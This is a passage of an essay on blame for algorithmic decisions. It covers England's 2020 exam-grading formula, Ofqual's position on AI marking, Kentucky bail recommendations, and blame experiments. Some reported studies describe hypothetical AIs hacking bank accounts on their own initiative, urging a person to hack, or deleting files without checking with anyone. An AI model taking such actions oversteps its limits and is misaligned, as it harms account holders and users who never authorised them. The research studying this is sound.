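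He would also need evidence that officers used the fact badly, or a fairness reason to ignore it even if they used it well. Evidence about accuracy needs updating because, as Recht notes, formulas become less accurate as the population changes, and some medical risk scores stay the same for decades.

People outside the bank must be able to find out which facts the score uses and test how much each one affects it. Publishing the code may not be enough. *Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* describes a gap between formal disclosure and an explanation that a court or an affected person can use, and reports proposals for system logs, traceable decisions and clear duties for public bodies.

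Finally, people must be able to appeal to someone who can change the result. This seems to bring back the discretion that the score was meant to remove, and the bail results suggest that this may go badly. The bank can limit the danger by treating two kinds of appeal differently. Any competent clerk could check whether Daniel missed three payments, because that takes very little discretion. Deciding whether his illness excuses them takes much more, so the bank could leave such exceptions to a few trained officers and record how the loans turn out, as Meehl proposed.

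## Who chose what the formula ignored: England's exam grades in 2020

In England in 2020, officials decided what a grading formula would ignore and wrote down their reasons, whereas at Daniel's bank perhaps nobody decided that illness should not count. The pandemic had stopped that summer's A-levels, the exams that students take at about 18 and that universities use to choose whom to admit. Exam boards instead calculated grades with a formula that their regulator, Ofqual, had designed. In large classes, the formula ignored the grades that students' teachers had proposed. On results day, Ofqual explained the method in *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), a report detailed enough to show which step introduced each omission.

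### How the formula worked

For each subject, Ofqual asked schools to rank their students and to give the grade each student would most likely have got in an exam. Ofqual trusted the ranks more, because research suggests that teachers are better at comparing students than at predicting their grades. The proposed grades turned out to be generous, and would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest available, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day.

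Ofqual called its solution the Direct Centre-level Performance method, "centre" being the exam boards' word for a school or college. For one subject at one school, it worked like this:

1. Take the school's results from 2017 to 2019. Let *c*ₖ be the share of its students who got grade *k* or better.
2. Build a national table. Sort earlier students into ten bands by their average score in GCSEs, the exams that students take at 16, and find what share of each band went on to get each A-level grade or better.
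3. Use the table to work out what share of the school's 2017–2019 students would have got grade *k* or better if they had followed the national pattern. Call this *p*ₖ.
4. Do the same for the class of 2020, and call the result *q*ₖ.
5. Find the share of students with a usable GCSE record, first among the earlier students and then in the 2020 class. Let *r* be the smaller of the two.
6. Predict *P*ₖ, the share of the 2020 class that should get grade *k* or better:

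   *P*ₖ = *c*ₖ + *r*(*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ)

7. Go down the teachers' rank order and hand out grades in these proportions. In a class of *n* students, the one ranked *ρ* gets the highest grade *k* for which (*ρ* − 0.5)/*n* ≤ *P*ₖ.
8. Give each student a notional mark based on these positions, then set the grade boundaries nationally so that results in the subject come close to the prediction for the whole country.

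The bracketed part of the formula compares the GCSE results of the class of 2020 with those of earlier classes. If the results match, this part is zero and the class of 2020 gets the same grades as earlier classes. When many GCSE records are missing, *r* is small and the new grades depend almost entirely on earlier classes' grades.

### The best student in a large class

The school and student in this example are invented, but the GCSE percentages come from a sample table in Ofqual's report. Between 2017 and 2019 the school entered 75 students for history. None got an A* or an A, and 15 got a B, so *c* is 0 for both top grades and 20% for a B or better. All 75 were in the fifth GCSE band from the top, and so are 24 of the 25 students in the 2020 class. The other, Amira, is in the second band. She has worked hard since her GCSEs, and her teachers rank her first and propose an A*. Everyone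 has a GCSE record, so *r* is 1.

Nationally, 6.7% of students in the fifth band get an A or better, compared with 44.8% in the second. So *p* for an A is 6.7%, and *q* is

(24 × 6.7% + 44.8%)/25 = 8.2%.

The predicted share of the class with an A or better is therefore

0 + 1 × (8.2% − 6.7%) = 1.5%.

The top student in a class of 25 needs this share to be at least (1 − 0.5)/25, or 2%, so Amira doesn't get an A. The same calculation gives 22% for a B or better, so she gets a B, two grades below the A* her teachers proposed. On the notional scale of 100 marks per grade, she is about two marks short of an A. A slightly lower national boundary would raise her to an A, but not to an A*.

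With GCSEs in the top band, where 78.6% of students get an A or better and 36.1% get an A*, Amira would have got an A but still no A*. Class size doesn't matter, as long as the class is large enough for the formula to apply in full, because her effect on the class average and the share needed for one top grade both shrink as the class grows. If a school has no record of a grade and the rest of the class resembles earlier ones, the best student gets that grade only if her band's chance of it is at least 50 percentage points higher than her classmates', and no band comes close to that margin for an A*.

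Amira's two years of A-level work could affect her grade only by moving her up the rank order, and she was already first.

### Small classes

Ofqual did not apply the formula in full to small classes, because no statistical method can reliably predict the grades of a handful of students. It measured size with an average that gives equal weight to the current class and the school's earlier entries:

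*s* = 1/(0.5/*n*₁ + 0.5/*n*₂),

where *n*₁ is the number of students in 2020 and *n*₂ the number in the earlier years. If *s* was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, as it is for Amira's class at 37.5, they had no effect. In between, Ofqual blended the two, giving the teachers' grades a weight of (15 − *s*)/10. A class of 6 at a school that had entered 12 students in earlier years has an *s* of 8, so the teachers' grades would count for 70%.

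If Amira had taken Latin in a class of four, at a school with six earlier entries, *s* would have been 4.8 and she would have received her A*. The same teachers could have judged her the same way in either class, but their judgement would have counted only in the class of four.

Ofqual knew this would push grades up in subjects with small classes. It considered marking everyone else down to cancel out the effect, but decided that would be unfair to students in large classes.

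### What an exam would have taken in

An ordinary exam year also leaves out a great deal, though different things.

| Evidence | In an exam year | In a large class in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Exam answers | Examiners mark them | None existed |
| Coursework and mock exams | Coursework counts in some subjects | Affected the grade only through the teachers' ranking |
| Illness or bereavement at exam time | Exam boards can make an allowance, called special consideration | Nothing comparable, since there was no exam to disrupt |
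| The student's GCSE results | Do not decide the student's grade | Went into the prediction for the whole class |
| The school's past results | Do not decide the student's grade | Were the starting point for the class's grades |
| The teachers' proposed grade | Does not count | Did not count |
| Challenges | The exam board can review the marking | The school could appeal; students themselves could do so only over bias or discrimination |

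Exam boards normally control grades statistically, using national predictions based on GCSE results to help set grade boundaries. The new step in 2020 was to make a separate prediction for each school, with no exam answers to compare it with. An exam leaves out most of what a teacher knows about a student, but it includes some of the student's own work.

Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, came close to saying this when he gave evidence to MPs on 2 September 2020 (transcript in the Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services*, 2020). He asked them to imagine 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss the grade in the exam. The formula in effect picked those 200 in advance, though each of them could reasonably think of themselves as an A-grade student. Taylor said the process felt unfair because students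 had not had "the appropriate degree of agency".

This explains the grievance better than the number of facts the formula left out does. More facts about Amira's school would have made the prediction more accurate on average, but she still would have had no way to affect it.

### Who got lower grades

Of the 718,276 A-level grades issued on 13 August, 39.1% were lower than teachers had proposed, nearly all by one grade. A further 58.7% were unchanged and 2.2% were higher. Results were still better than the year before. The share of grades at A or above rose from 25.2% in 2019 to 27.6%, though the teachers' proposals would have raised it to 37.7%. Ofqual could therefore truthfully describe the formula as generous even to a student whose grades it had lowered.

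The rule for small classes helped some kinds of school more than others. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, but by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which tend to have large classes. Taylor told the Education Committee that private schools would have gained even more if teachers' grades had been used everywhere. That is a reason to use some formula, but it doesn't explain why college teachers' judgement should count for less.

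Ofqual also compared students by sex, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs and family income. It found that the gaps between groups were similar to those of earlier years, and concluded that the process had not introduced bias. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, told Ofqual's witnesses that, for grades of C and above, poorer students' results had fallen 10.42% below their teachers' proposals, compared with 8.34% for richer students. Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's research director, answered that the final grade is what affects people's lives. Both sets of figures can be right if teachers were more optimistic about poorer students.

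Neither would have revealed what happened to Amira. A formula can give many individuals the wrong grade without showing any difference between groups, provided its mistakes fall evenly across them. Taylor estimated that roughly a third of students would have got one grade higher or lower in an exam, and said nobody could tell which students they were. Ofqual's accuracy tests, which used 2019 results, also assumed that teachers had ranked everyone correctly.

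Students like Amira resemble Meehl's professor with the broken leg, because anyone who knew them could see why the usual prediction didn't fit. Meadows told MPs that about 0.2% of results looked anomalous, which would be around 1,400 A-level grades. One MP found this hard to believe after hearing from a college where the formula had lowered the grades of over 70% of students. Ofqual had foreseen the problem and considered adding rules to catch such cases, but its lawyers advised that the rules would be arbitrary. It decided to rely on appeals instead, and was planning for exam boards to contact the students most likely to have a good case.

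### Who decided what

The exam answers were missing because the government had cancelled the exams. On 16 March Ofqual had advised ministers in writing that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for everyone would be "challenging, if not impossible". It preferred to hold the exams with students spaced apart or, failing that, to delay them. Two days later the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that the exams would not take place. According to Taylor, he had not consulted Ofqual again.

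The limit on how far grades could rise also came from Williamson. On 23 March he told Parliament that the pattern of grades should be similar to that of other years, and he then issued a formal direction to Ofqual. The direction did not dictate any individual's grade, but because teachers had proposed far higher grades than usual, some students' grades had to be lowered.

Ofqual chose how to bring the grades down. When Halfon asked whether Ofqual alone had made the decisions about the algorithm, Taylor said that it had. Meadows described working with about 20 technical experts from the exam boards, but added that "the decisions taken were ours". Ofqual published its reason for ignoring teachers' grades in large classes, which was that some schools had been much more generous than others and counting their grades would have rewarded students for attending a generous school. It had consulted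 the public on the principle in April.

So someone chose each important omission. Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines does not excuse these people, because the formula was fixed and Ofqual had tried out 11 or 12 versions before choosing one. Ignorance does not excuse them either, because a paper to ministers on 1 May warned of widespread dissatisfaction with the grades, and on 7 August Ofqual briefed the prime minister's office about the risk to unusually strong students.

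It is harder to say whether these people deserve blame. Williamson made his choice within days, at the start of a pandemic, when nobody knew how long schools would stay closed. His critics can point out that Germany held its exams, though Taylor told MPs that the exams met strong resistance there too.

Ofqual's main excuse is that elected ministers make policy and it had to carry the policy out. But Taylor himself said that Ofqual could refuse a direction that directly contradicted its legal duties, one of which was to make sure that grades commanded public confidence. In March it could still hope that they would, because students unhappy with their grades could sit an exam in the autumn and universities might hold places open until January. By July, Taylor said, it was clear that the autumn exams were no real alternative. Ofqual went ahead anyway, so its excuse is much weaker for those last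 weeks than for the spring.

Taylor defended the design to the end. He thought the fundamental mistake was believing that the public would ever accept calculated grades. He pointed out that Scotland had given more weight to teachers' judgements and people had rejected its results too. Scotland's experience is some evidence that a better formula would not have saved the policy. Taylor's explanation also places the biggest mistake at a stage when ministers were in charge. Halfon summed up Ofqual's written statement as "Not me, guv". Taylor replied that Ofqual accepted its share of responsibility, and said he had apologised to students and parents.

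### The reversal

Just before results day, the Education Secretary, Gavin Williamson, announced that students could use their mock exam results to appeal. Ofqual doubted that many schools had held mocks strict enough to rely on. On the afternoon of Saturday 15 August it published rules for these appeals, which its chair, Roger Taylor, said it had cleared with Williamson's office. That evening Williamson telephoned to say that the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at about ten o'clock, and Ofqual took the rules off its website the same night. By Sunday evening it had decided that the teachers' grades were the only acceptable option, and on Monday the government announced the change. Students kept the higher of the teachers' grade and the formula's grade.

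For most of that time it was hard to find anyone who would explain the grades in public. Halfon said education journalists could not get through to Ofqual, which referred everything to the Department for Education. Taylor said Ofqual stayed quiet because the two bodies disagreed and saying so would have added to the confusion. Students had no one to question about the formula while their university places depended on it, which comes close to Davies's accountability sink.

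The reversal put people back in charge of the grades, but it didn't make the grades easy to challenge or guarantee students an explanation. Some teachers had believed that they could not propose an A* if nobody at their school had got one the year before. Ofqual said that its guidance contained no such rule, although it had suggested past results as a check. Students at cautious schools now had lower grades than similar students at generous ones, and they still could not appeal solely because they disagreed with their teachers' judgment. One MP reported more complaints about the reversal than about the original results, including some from students who said their schools would not even discuss the grade.

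### The "mutant algorithm"

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed the affair on a "mutant algorithm", which suggests that the formula had stopped doing what its makers intended. An MP asked Meadows when it had mutated, and she replied that she didn't believe it ever had. The record supports her. Ofqual noted in its report that results had risen most in subjects with many small classes, and took this as a sign that the method was "operating as intended". The formula also kept grades much closer to the previous year's than the teachers' proposals would have, as Johnson's government had asked.

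Johnson's phrase fits much of Rubel and colleagues' definition of agency laundering. His government was responsible for a policy that a formula carried out, and he spoke as if the formula tended to go its own way, which it did not. But the phrase failed to conceal who was responsible. By 2 September a committee of MPs had put more than 100 questions to the people who designed the formula, and anyone could read who had ordered what. This was possible because the regulator had a clear legal duty, a written record and a parliament to answer to, whereas Daniel has nothing like this when he complains to his bank.

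*"The algorithm will screw you"* (Heaton and colleagues, 2023) examined how the public assigned blame by analysing the grammar of more than 18,000 tweets about the grades. Tweets variously described the algorithm, the government and Ofqual as acting, and some used passive phrases that named nobody. Students attracted little blame. This mixture suggests that Johnson had not persuaded everyone to blame only the software. But grammar is an uncertain guide to blame, because someone who writes that the algorithm took away their university place may be saying only how it happened, and may still hold the minister responsible.

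### Machines that read the essay

Software that marks essays avoids the main complaint about 2020, because it uses the student's own work. But in September 2023 the regulator, Ofqual, told England's exam boards that using AI as the sole marker breaks its rules, according to Tes' *How Ofqual plans to cope with AI*. Part of the reason is that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person" who judges what a student has achieved, as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains.

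Ofqual (2026) kept to this position in January, calling AI promising for training examiners and checking their work but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. A policy update in July left the approach unchanged, according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The official guide *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026) confirms that human examiners, most of them current or former teachers, mark all written GCSE and A-level exams.

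Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that AI still makes mistakes and that its marks are hard to challenge, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that he said in the same session that students should be able to ask why they got a particular mark, and that appeals would become "complex and difficult" if AI had marked the work first.

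The first reason may not last. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* describes a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked human marks more than 91% of the time, over tens of thousands of answers. The system passed answers to a person when its confidence was lower. The association represents the digital assessment industry, so it has an interest in the result, and about 1,800 marks in every 20,000 would still differ from the checked ones. But human marking is also imperfect. At the 2020 hearing, an MP cited research suggesting that about a quarter of grades might change if a senior examiner marked the work again, and Ofqual's acting chief regulator accepted that grades are reliable only to within one grade either way.

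The second reason is stronger, and it depends on the kind of software. *Principles of AI use in marking*, Joanna Williamson's 2026 working paper for Ofqual, compares older marking programs with general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots. The designers of an older program choose which features of an answer it will count, and experts can work out exactly how it reached a mark. With a language model, nobody can easily tell which features produced the mark, and the same essay may get a different mark the second time. If a student's best argument earned nothing, the older program's designers could tell the student whether they had left such arguments out, but with a language model it is possible that nobody made that decision.

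In 2020, anyone with the formula and the figures could work out that Amira had lost her A* because her teachers' grade didn't count, and could then ask Ofqual why it didn't. An AI marker might read every word she wrote, yet give her a grade that is harder to dispute.

Requiring human involvement doesn't remove this difficulty. Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots* reports on a dispute over advice from the Joint Council for Qualifications, which represents the exam boards. The advice lets teachers use chatbots to help mark coursework, provided that AI is never the sole or main marker. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at St Paul's School in London, objected that teachers had received no training and that there was no evidence that general chatbots mark fairly. The council replied that expert human oversight keeps someone accountable. But a teacher who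 copies a chatbot's mark counts as the marker under the rules, even though they can't explain the mark to a student as a teacher who read the essay before checking it with a chatbot could. Joanna Williamson says regulators have yet to settle how much human involvement is enough for accountability.

Bauckham has also warned that AI can "extend beyond the rules initially set by humans", especially in cases nobody anticipated (Dyson, 2026, *More 'scrutiny' of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*). A minister who blamed an AI marker for departing from its instructions might therefore be telling the truth, unlike Johnson. It would still be a poor excuse, because the regulator had publicly warned of this.

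## Whether scores give officials cover: bail judges and experiments on blame

A minister who blames a formula gains little unless other people accept the excuse. Researchers can study both whether people accept it and whether officials expect them to. They have studied officials using records from American bail courts, which show what judges did before and after they started receiving recommendations. They have also studied onlookers through experiments in which people assign blame, punishment or legal fault.

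### Why a bail judge might want cover

If a judge releases a defendant without requiring money and the defendant then commits a crime, reporters will ask who let them out. Requiring money is safer for the judge, because nobody can show that a person who stayed in jail would have behaved well outside. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes the case of Keith White, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. A judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

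Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, treats the judge's choice as a comparison of costs. Let *m* be the chance that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence if released without money bail, and *C* the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let *d* be the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *D* the cost that the judge attaches to this. The judge requires money when

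*m* × *C* > *d* × *D*.

Suppose *m* is 20%, *C* is 10, *d* is 50% and *D* is 3. The left side is 2 and the right side is 1.5, so the judge requires money.

A recommendation to release the defendant could change the result in two ways. The judge could learn from it that the risk is lower than it seemed, which reduces *m*. It could also reduce *C*, because a judge who followed an official recommendation can put some of the blame on whoever issued it. If *C* falls from 10 to 7, the left side drops to 1.4 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the risk hasn't changed. To separate these effects, Albright needed a court where judges already knew the risk when the recommendations arrived.

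### The change in Kentucky

From March 2011, court staff in Kentucky scored defendants with a 12-question checklist. A new charge while another case was pending added seven points. Earlier misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and the lack of a settled local address added two each, and having no verified means of support added one. Staff called scores up to 5 low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high, so a defendant with all five of these factors was high risk, while one with only the first four was moderate. An officer then described the case to a judge by telephone and could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes.

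In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants and did not change the checklist. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without money bail. To match that practice, the legislature would have had to set the cutoff at 4 points instead of 14. The checklist did not determine where the cutoff should be, just as the credit formula did not determine the minimum score at Daniel's bank.

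### Two comparisons and an adjustment

Albright studied about 131,000 cases up to June 2013. The same law had told police to stop arresting people for some minor offences, so Albright left those offences out.

One analysis compares low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones. High-risk defendants had no recommendation before or after June 2011, so anything else that made judges more lenient that summer should have affected their cases too. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail, initially 31%, rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about 50%.

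The other comparison looks only at defendants close to the line between 13 and 14 points, who were very similar. After the law took effect, those just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The gap was already 6.5 percentage points before the law, because judges heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and because defendants with 14 points more often had felony convictions. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves about 6.2 percentage points, an increase of roughly 40% relative to the 16% of defendants with 14 points whom judges released.

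Both figures could be too high. Officers had previously been free to leave the risk level out of the telephone call, whereas the new law required judges to consider it. If some judges had not been hearing the level, the law gave them new information as well as a recommendation, and the comparisons mix the two effects. The 50% is therefore an upper bound. For cases near the line, Albright estimates how much to take off:

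1. Look at the line between 5 and 6 points. The label changes there from low to moderate, but the recommendation is the same on both sides, so any jump in leniency comes from the label.
2. This jump was 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. If every judge used the label afterwards, then judges had used it in about 7.9/9.9, or 80%, of earlier cases.
3. Return to the line between 13 and 14 points. The earlier gap of 6.5 points reflects a label that judges used 80% of the time, plus the difference in felony convictions. The label's full effect is therefore at most 6.5/0.80, or 8.1 points.
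4. Judges heard the label for the first time in the remaining 20% of cases. This can explain at most 0.20 × 8.1, or 1.6 points, of the change.
5. The recommendation's own effect is then between 4.6 and 6.2 points, which is 30–40% of the 16% starting level.

The 80% is a rough figure because the adjustment relies on less than three months of data from before the law and assumes that judges used the label equally often at both lines.

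Albright also ran a check that didn't depend on such an estimate, using the roughly 7% of cases that involved a misdemeanour charge and a defendant with a score of zero, which meant no criminal record, no missed court dates and no pending case. Any judge could see that these people were low risk, so hearing the label should have made little difference. Judges had been releasing 66% of them without money bail, and the law raised that share by 14 to 15 percentage points.

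### What the judges' motives might have been

If recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, they should have had little effect in Kentucky. Albright concludes that the results fit the theory that recommendations reduce a judge's liability, in the sense of exposure to blame. McKay quotes Albright as saying that some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature instead of the judge.

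But the court records don't include judges' reasons, and other motives would produce the same figures as a wish for cover. In Albright's inequality, a judge also becomes more lenient if *D* rises, and the law may have persuaded judges that it was wrong to jail low-risk people for lack of money. It probably didn't change their minds about jail in general, because high-risk defendants fared much the same as before. Judges may also have felt a duty to do what the legislature asked, or found it easier to agree than to explain a refusal.

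Whatever the motive, judges still required money in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it, since adding 15 points to 31% gives 46%.

If Kentucky's judges did gain cover, it came from other people. A judge who says "the legislature recommended this" is telling the truth and naming a body that voters can question. But when Ruth tells Daniel that the computer decided, she doesn't say who bought the system or chose the minimum score.

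Developers sometimes place responsibility on the people who use their systems. After researchers found that a healthcare algorithm was racially biased, the company that made it replied that the algorithm's recommendation was only one of many things doctors were meant to consider. As Albright points out, Kentucky's judges also had plenty of other information, but the recommendation they received still changed their decisions.

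### When judges mention the score

Interviews can provide some evidence about motive that court records lack. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

Many of the judges doubted that the scores were accurate but still used them when short of time. One described running into court without having read the file and turning straight to the number. Another found very high and very low scores useful, but middle scores much less so.

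Judges ignored scores that conflicted with their own view of a case. Judge Garcia dismissed a high score for a 62-year-old charged with possessing 0.1 grams of crack, because the score was based on a long criminal record. In a hearing that Esthappan watched, Garcia also detained a defendant with a low score who had used a gun with an extended magazine. Her tool did not take weapons into account, so she thought it had left out what mattered most.

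The judges also worried about news coverage. In one court they spoke of a newspaper rule, which meant they didn't want to read tomorrow about a decision they had made today. Judge Hall admitted that he sometimes cited the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wanted someone locked up, he would explain that the score and the statute guided him.

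Hall's remark is the clearest evidence of cover in the interviews, and it is believable partly because it reflects badly on him. He was laundering his agency, in Rubel and colleagues' sense, if he had already decided to release the defendant and cited the score to end the argument, because that concealed his own part in the decision. If the score helped persuade him, he gave the victim a real reason for the release.

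Judges opened many hearings by announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When they departed from a score, they usually said they were doing so "despite" the score, then gave a brief moral assessment of the case. Esthappan argues that the tools gave judges more discretion, because the judges decided when the score counted.

Esthappan concludes that judges used scores mainly to justify harsh decisions. The examples support this only in part, since Hall was defending a lenient decision and Garcia detained the man with the gun against his score. As Esthappan also observes, judges face no political consequences for being harsher than a score suggests, so they need cover mostly when they release someone, and a high score removes it. Albright cites a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a defendant released on low bail killed someone.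 Those calls came partly because the bail did not match the risk assessment.

The interviews took place in other courts about ten years after Kentucky's law, and Esthappan did not measure how often judges did what they described. The interviews show that some judges think of scores as protection, which makes Albright's explanation more plausible but does not prove it for Kentucky.

### Punishing people who followed advice

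Judges who expect a score to protect them from public blame could be wrong. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested how people treat someone who follows bad advice. Sixty decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while 40 went to a charity that offsets carbon emissions. Most of them first read advice recommending one option or the other, written by either a person or the language model GPT-4.

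A representative sample of 633 Americans then learned what the decision-makers had chosen, what the advice had been and whether it came from a person or an AI. They could spend up to 20 points of their own money to punish each decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent.

Participants spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a decision-maker who had been selfish without any advice. They spent 4.34 points, about a fifth less, if the advice had encouraged selfishness, and 6.12 if it had encouraged generosity. So they punished selfishness less when it followed bad advice and more when it went against good advice. If Kentucky's judges were looking for cover, they would have expected this pattern.

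Participants spent about the same amount on punishment whether the selfish advice came from an AI (4.33 points) or a human (4.35 points), and the sample was large enough to rule out a gap of more than about a third of a point. They said a human adviser bore slightly more of the responsibility than an AI one, by about two points on a scale of 100, but their punishments didn't reflect this difference.

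This counts against the idea that software protects people from blame better than a committee would because it seems more neutral. But Leib and colleagues told participants that the AI worked by predicting the next word, like the text prediction on a phone, a description that gives it little authority. People might see a court's validated risk score as more authoritative.

Advice reduces a person's blame even less when it recommends a crime. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants about an AI that told a person to make money by hacking bank accounts. They rated his blame at 87 out of 100 when he obeyed, and at 94 when the AI told him only to make money and he thought of the hacking himself.

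### Blame for the person working with the machine

An official who works with a machine may attract more blame than one who works with a colleague. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, with 1,801 participants, about bank employees who process loans in pairs. An audit finds that a pair has made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay, but participants do not learn which member was at fault. The employee's partner is another person for some participants and an AI system for others.

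In every experiment, participants held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI. In one experiment, 602 people judged an employee who was a stranger to them. Those who read that the employee's team had falsified customers' finances rated the employee's responsibility at about 65 out of 100 with an AI partner and 51 with a human one. The gap was similar for a less serious mistake, a filing error that forced another team to work overtime. Participants who imagined being the employee also took on more responsibility when their partner was an AI, although people usually try to avoid blame. Across the experiments, the effect ranged from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations, which is small to fairly large by the usual conventions in psychology. Nyilasy and colleagues had not registered their predictions in advance.

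Most of these experiments used a slider with the employee at one end and the partner at the other, so any responsibility taken from the partner went to the employee. Someone who thinks software can't be responsible for anything would have to push the slider all the way towards the employee, even if they thought the employee deserved no more blame than before. The first experiment was the only one whose slider labels mentioned just the employee, running from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", and it found the smallest effect, at 48 points compared with 41. Nyilasy and colleagues therefore have good evidence that employees get a larger share of the responsibility when they work with an AI, but weaker evidence that people blame them more in total.

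Participants thought the employee had more freedom to act than the AI did, and this explained a little under half of the effect in the experiment that measured it. Their beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect. If perceived freedom matters, the public might judge Ruth less harshly after learning that she could not override the score, although Nyilasy and colleagues did not test this.

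Carro and Lagnado removed the uncertainty about who did what. In their stories, someone's bank account always gets hacked, but the person and the AI play different parts. Participants rated each one's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one without excusing the other.

| What happens in the story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to hack accounts, and it does | 87 | 47 |
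| The person tells the AI to make money, and it chooses to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
| The AI tells the person to hack accounts, and he does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI tells the person to make money, and he chooses to hack accounts | 94 | 26 |

When only the person or only the machine chose the crime, participants put more of the blame on the one that chose it. When one ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the person more in either role. The comparison between the two roles is slightly less reliable than the others because Carro and Lagnado recruited the participants for the last two stories separately.

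A user can apparently gain some cover from a machine that picks its own methods. Participants gave a blame rating of 50 to a user who had only asked for money, and 87 to one who had ordered the hacking. This seems fair, because the first user had asked for nothing wrong. But when Carro and Lagnado described the same AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out, the first user's rating fell from 50 to 28. That drop is harder to defend, because the user had done the same thing in both cases.

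### Blame for the people who supplied it

The people who could most easily use a scoring system to avoid blame are those who built or chose it, like the head of lending and the firm's engineers. Carro and Lagnado added a developer to two of their stories. In one, the developer knew from testing that the AI could attack banks and released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer skipped the safety tests. In both, participants judged the developer a major cause of the harm. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user, clearly so when the user had only asked for money, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

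Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business files. Each juror judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65% of the fault for deleting files without checking with anyone, and thought the company that deployed it deserved no separate blame.

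Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Suppose a juror had first given the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If the deployer answers for everything its system does, the deployer's share should rise to 55%. By this measure, jurors shifted some of the AI's fault to the victim or the user in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI.

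A juror might instead scale up everyone's share in proportion, which gives about 12%, 47% and 41%. The victim's and user's shares rise a little, but they stay the same relative to the deployer's. The stricter measure doesn't count this as shifting fault, which makes it the better test of whether jurors spared the deployer. By that measure, fault moved from the AI to the victim or user in 27% of verdicts, so a substantial minority of jurors spared the deployer, though most did not.

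### Why the results differ

Nyilasy and colleagues found that people hold the human more responsible, while in some of Carro and Lagnado's stories people blamed the AI more. The results probably differ mainly because of what participants knew. When a bank audit doesn't identify the culprit, people rely on their general beliefs, and most people believe employees have more freedom than software. In the hacking stories, participants could see who had chosen the crime. Earlier research on automated cars and robots, which Carro and Lagnado review, is just as mixed.

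The experiments also compared different things. Leib and colleagues compared an AI adviser with a human one, and their participants knew that the decision-maker had freely made the selfish choice, which leaves little blame for either adviser. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee alongside an AI with an employee alongside a colleague, while Carro and Lagnado compared a person with an AI in the same story.

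How participants gave their answers also matters. Unlike separate scales, a slider between two parties or a verdict that must add up to 100% treats blame as a fixed quantity. Punishment differs from both kinds of rating because it costs the punisher money, and a quarter of Leib and colleagues' participants never punished anyone. Participants in that study could also punish only the decision-maker, which may have led them to think less about the adviser.

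None of the experiments involved a judge who followed a risk score or an official who chose a system knowing what it left out. The closest evidence suggests that people are punished somewhat less when they follow a recommendation, and that a human's recommendation would reduce punishment as much as a machine's.

### Blame that people give and blame that people deserve

Carro and Lagnado say their research describes how people judge, not how they should. The distinction matters partly because people's verdicts can change when nothing about the wrongdoing has. One of Nguyen and colleagues' jurors started with the division of fault from the example above. After learning that the AI could not bear fault, this juror cut the deployer's share from 40% to 30% and raised the victim's from 10% to 25%, though the victim had done nothing more. Scaling up the remaining shares proportionally would have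 added only about two points to the victim's.

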